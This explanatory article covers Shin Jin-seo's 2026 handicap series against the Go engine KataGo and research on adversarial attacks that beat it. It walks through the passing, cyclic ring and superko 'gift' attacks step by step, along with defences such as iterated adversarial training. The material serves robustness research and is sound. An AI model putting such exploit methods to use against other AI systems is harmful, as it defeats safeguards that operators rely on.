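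Shin had five hours a game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. In a game of 300 moves, KataGo would calculate for at most 50 minutes. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a short news item labelled as AI-generated. The hardware is the least certain of these details. The first official KataGo release to support transformers came eight days after the last game.

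KataGo won the first game on 17 July. Shin resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. He opened with a long, well-known corner sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that midway through the game he had thought he was losing. The game took about 4 hours and 50 minutes, and reports differ on whether it lasted 290 or 299 moves. The win made Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

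Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points. He avoided large fights, took solid territory, and from move 80 launched an attack that gave him a large area from the top of the board to the centre. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts his lead at the start of that game at 18.5 points and his win rate at 99%, but that rate assumed that Black would play like KataGo. People in the Go world had said before the series that even one win would be a success for him.

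PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin's two-stone handicap, which is essential to understanding the result. A close series at that handicap suggests that the two sides are about two stones apart. If they were equally strong, Shin should have won nearly every game with that advantage.

KataGo narrowed Shin's lead even in the two games it lost. The handicap stones put Shin about 17 or 18 points ahead before KataGo's first move. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained roughly 13 points in the second and 6 in the third. These figures give only a rough idea of how an even game would go, since a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety.

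Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If Shin had only a 25% chance of winning each two-stone game, he would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. KataGo had overwhelmingly won its earlier two-stone games against professionals, so the gap is probably larger for most of them. The estimate applies to 20 seconds a move on that hardware, and more time or a stronger network should widen the gap.

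None of the three games was even, so they test the definition indirectly. Earlier, a prototype of ELF OpenGo had beaten Shin and three other top professionals in even games, and KataGo's 2019 network was already stronger than that prototype. KataGo has improved a great deal since then. Together with the handicap result, this makes a strong case that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play, even with a short time limit and a few consumer graphics cards. After the series, Shin said he would like to try again from a less favourable position, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). A series with a smaller handicap would measure the gap more closely.

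## Robustness: attacks that beat KataGo and attempts to stop them

Robustness is how well an engine performs against an opponent searching for its weaknesses. Shin Jin-seo was trying to play good Go, so his games tested KataGo's average strength instead. One measure of robustness is exploitability, which is the best result any opponent could get against a player, minus the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute exploitability for a game as large as Go, but any opponent that beats the engine sets a lower limit on it.

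In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues built an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. This is much better evidence of a fault in KataGo than losing to a stronger player would be, since a perfect player would beat it and a program trained for longer might too. KataGo beats professionals, so the results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of Elo ratings can describe them.

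### How the adversary learned

The adversary learned through a modified version of AlphaZero's training loop. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, called the victim, instead of itself, and it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The other change was to the search. In self-play, a program uses its own policy to predict both sides' moves. The adversary's search instead drew the victim's moves from the victim's policy, so it explored what KataGo was likely to play, even where a good player would do something else. The researchers could run the victim's network on any position, as can anyone with a copy of KataGo, but they did not use its weights directly.

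This prediction does not account for the victim's own search. A more accurate version ran a full victim search at every such point, but that multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits, and the simpler version worked well enough.

The adversary's network started from random weights and would have lost every game to a strong KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early KataGo networks without search. They moved to stronger networks and longer searches whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. KataGo's extra training targets, such as ownership, helped the adversary learn even from lost games.

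### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022 when KataGo played without search. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the empty areas that touched these stones did not count as KataGo's territory, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

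KataGo's passing was a real mistake, although some people objected that it was just passing as a human would in a won game. Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, and it lost under rules that it had trained on. The attack worked only when KataGo searched very little. Even the version of the adversary's search that used more compute won 88% of games when KataGo had 8 visits a move, which was about the most search the attack could beat.

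Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack with a simple rule that barred KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and the rule hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, it learned the cyclic attack.

### A cyclic attack, step by step

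*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, shows how the attack works by going through a later game move by move. In that game, the attacker played against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which used 65,536 visits a move.

The adversary, playing Black, first forms a group in the centre. KataGo surrounds it, which is normally reasonable, and by about move 98 has a loose ring of stones around it. The adversary finishes the shape of its inner group at move 122.

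KataGo then links its stones into a complete ring, while the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The ring is caught between two enemy groups and doesn't have two eyes. As late as move 210, KataGo could still save it by connecting it to other stones or capturing one of those groups, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary captures the whole ring at move 217 and wins by 128.5 points.

In games like this, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Search helps only if it finds the capture while KataGo can still prevent it. The adversary often gives its outer groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo would have to start attacking them many moves earlier.

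In most versions of the attack, the inner group has few liberties, and an amateur would easily see the defence, which is to capture that group before losing the ring.

### How well it worked

The cyclic adversary, using 600 visits a move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the mid-2022 network using 4,096. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits a move and 72% of 50 when KataGo used 10 million, though with so few games the true figure for 10 million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but far too slowly to be a practical defence.

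Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train the victim by the original estimate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate of the victim's training compute, which reduces the share to 10%.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS Go server, with no computer help during play. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would win practically every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

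The adversary did much worse against other engines, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it kept mispredicting these opponents. Even 3.5% is remarkable for a program that loses to beginners, and it won those games with the same ring. Wu tried test positions on both engines and on MiniGo, another AlphaZero-type program, and all three badly misjudged the rings. The low win rates therefore reflect the adversary's specialised training more than the safety of the other engines.

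### KataGo's own defence

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's volunteer run began using positions with a cyclic attack under way to start 0.08% of its self-play games. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in new examples. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

The defence did not hold when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the strongest network of December 2023 and found two weaknesses.

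One attack used the familiar ring with a different shape inside. The other, the gift attack, relies on the positional superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a dead group next to a place where KataGo can sacrifice two stones for no benefit. KataGo does so, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally recapture one stone at once, but here that would repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, which brings the dead group back to life.

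The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman. It stops working a little above 1,000 visits. For the attack to work, KataGo must search enough to rate the sacrifice highly but not enough to find what follows. Pelrine carried out the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512.

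In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the new cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine copied this attack too, and on his third try beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

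### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to balance robustness against ordinary strength, and they learned of new attacks only when somebody found them. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence, starting from the mid-2022 network. They trained KataGo against the current adversary until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each defence phase, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

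KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the adversary trained after the final defence still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. It also attacked rings, but ones built around a small diamond of four stones. A person would recognise nearly the same attack as before and could stop it with the same defence.

Two other adversaries, trained only against the final KataGo and not the intermediate versions, did less well. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, reports that they won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much harder to extend to long searches.

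Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while the nine defences took 282. Blocking a known attack takes little compute compared with finding enough different attacks to train against.

### A different kind of network

All the engines known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks. To test whether this caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer instead. It learned from self-play and won two of three games against professionals.

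The original adversary, which had never played against this network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of these engines to attack.

The table puts the main cyclic attacks together. The attacker's share of training includes all the earlier training it built on.

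| Victim | Attacker's training as a share of the victim's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, mid-2022 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
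| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% at 65,536 |

In the paper's introduction, Tseng and colleagues report a higher win rate of 92% against KataGo's own defence. The version published in 2025 also includes a 90% win rate for the final adversary of the nine rounds. They don't give a visit count for either figure, but the attacks won far less often at 4,096 visits, so both almost certainly refer to shorter searches.

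The transformer result also calls for some caution, because the network had only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than the adversary, and was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. The latest evidence is from 2024, and the newest official KataGo network tested dates from May of that year. These tests suggest that KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 would not be enough to remove the weakness, but they did not include the new networks.

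### Why rings?

Wu gave his own explanation in the comments on a 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggested that a convolutional network counts a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties to the total from one side before passing the result to the other.

This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circle back to where they started. A network that doesn't track which liberties it has counted may count a ring's six liberties as 12 or 18, making the ring look safe. Small rings, such as those around a single eye, are common enough for the network to learn separately. Wu estimated that large rings in danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, too few to make a better method worth learning.

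The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his explanation, since it fails only when the surrounding stones form a large ring. In many positions, breaking the ring by editing the board removes the mistake, even when the inner group remains surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

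The transformer shows the same pattern. Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position that Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. This supports Wu's claim that the ring causes the mistake, but it is also evidence that the mistake doesn't require convolution. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better.

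Rarity in the training games fits the evidence better, though the number of games can't be the only factor. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played almost a fifth of its training games against cyclic adversaries and still lost to a new variation. Those games were too alike, since each adversary had its own preferred shape.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. Self-play does little to encourage a program to explore positions that both sides misjudge, because its opponent has the same habits. In their experiments, the transformer became vulnerable early in training, and further training made it stronger but no less vulnerable. The same happened to a convolutional network trained for comparison. This is suggestive, but all these networks learned mainly by self-play, so the experiments cannot separate its effect from that of other shared features. Training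 against a varied population of opponents would be a better test. Tseng and colleagues recommend related methods but did not try them.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post concludes that there are probably no superhuman Go programs yet, because strong amateurs can beat the best programs. Wang, Tseng and their colleagues still call KataGo's ordinary play superhuman and treat robustness as a separate property.

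Critics of the post's conclusion replied that the attack was hardly a human achievement, because a program had found it by querying a fixed copy of KataGo millions of times, using a substantial fraction of the computation that went into training KataGo. One commenter imagined doing the same to a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and doubted that someone who used the result to beat Carlsen would really have outplayed him. Defenders of the conclusion answered that players have always prepared with computers, and that the score of a match doesn't depend on where a player's knowledge came from.

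The objection is fair about how the attack was discovered, but Pelrine needed no access to KataGo's network while playing, and his method also beat Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against. Tseng and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't compare attackers. An engine is "human-robust" if there is no point in its games at which an ordinary skilled player, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do much better. KataGo is far stronger than any professional in ordinary games, but it can make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. It fails the test even if an amateur takes over, because an amateur would almost always save the ring.

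The defences have somewhat increased the compute needed for an attack. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train in all, compared with 2,223 for the original, and won less often at the same number of visits. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. But attackers can reuse most of their training from one network to the next. Adapting the adversary for the May 2023 network to the one released a year later took only 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the newer network.
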